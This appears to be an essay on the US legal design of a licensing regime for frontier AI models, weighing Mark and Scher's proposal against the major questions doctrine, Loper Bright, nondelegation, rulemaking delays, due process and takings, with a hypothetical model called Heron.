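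Congress could let the agency decide which models need approval if the statute clearly gave it that power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency settles an issue of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to move electricity production away from coal because the statutory phrase "best system of emission reduction" didn't clearly authorise such a large change. An instruction to "make AI safe" would likewise be too vague to authorise an agency to control the industry's main products.

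The statute should name the steps that need approval, such as training a covered model, using it internally, selling access to it and publishing its weights. It could define a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the agency adopts another definition. It should also set goals for the agency, such as identifying models that could help cause mass deaths.

An explicit power to redefine covered models would also help the agency under *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended courts' deference to agencies on unclear laws. The Supreme Court accepted in that case that Congress may authorise an agency to define a term. A judge would then check whether the agency's definition was reasonable and within the limits Congress set, instead of choosing the best definition.

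Congress can't hand over its lawmaking power entirely, but the courts have long required only that it give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A list of harms and factors to consider should satisfy that. The text of the EU's treaties is stricter and lets lawmakers delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Even so, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or national governments veto the change.

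The agency would also have to act quickly enough for its definitions to be useful. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and up to 90 more afterwards. Getting a new reporting form approved can take another 208 days, followed by a final review of about 60 days. They want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures.

A complete exemption would go too far. Courts can cancel a rule that ignores important evidence, and public comments help an agency find its mistakes before a judge does. The November chip rule is a better model for urgent changes because it took effect at once but gave the public 60 days to comment. Relying on the general exception for emergencies would be riskier, since a federal judge cancelled the government's COVID-19 mask rule for transport partly because officials hadn't justified skipping public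 comment.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which means the government can't take someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Courts decide what is fair by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government.

A company whose approval the agency wants to cancel has a stronger claim to a hearing than one applying for the first time. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he was likely to be at fault. Heron's developer could expect a similar hearing before it lost its approval. In emergencies, courts have let officials act before a hearing, for example to seize spoiled food. The agency could stop a dangerous model at once,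 but it should hear the company soon afterwards.

Mark and Scher recommend approvals that expire, so that no company gains a permanent right to its licence. This may achieve less than they expect, because under the general law on federal agencies, a company that applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity can usually keep operating until the agency decides. This rule would prevent a slow agency from interrupting a useful service, but it could keep a risky model running during a long review. Congress could make an exception for models that fail a new test.

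Anthropic got much less protection in June, when it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's briefing *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control official, told Congress the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Anthropic had no formal chance to challenge that evaluation beforehand. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on agency procedure and court review, which is another reason not to use them for routine approval of models.

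A company has a right to respond even when the government's evidence against it is partly secret. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to respond, but had no right to see the classified evidence. On that reasoning, an AI agency could keep its hacking tests secret if it gave Heron's developer the unclassified results, and a judge could read the rest in private.

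The agency would also need to explain why it treated similar models differently. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a homeowner complained that her village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue, because unequal treatment without any rational basis can be unconstitutional even when it affects only one person. Such claims seldom succeed, but if the agency refused Heron and approved a rival with the same test results, Heron's developer could also argue under ordinary administrative law that the decision was arbitrary.

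Mark and Scher leave open whether a developer could claim compensation for a model it had spent heavily to build and couldn't release. The claim would be stronger if the government had allowed training without warning that it might refuse a release. Requiring approval before training would reduce the risk of a successful claim, because the agency could state in writing that permission to build Heron was not a promise to let anyone use it.
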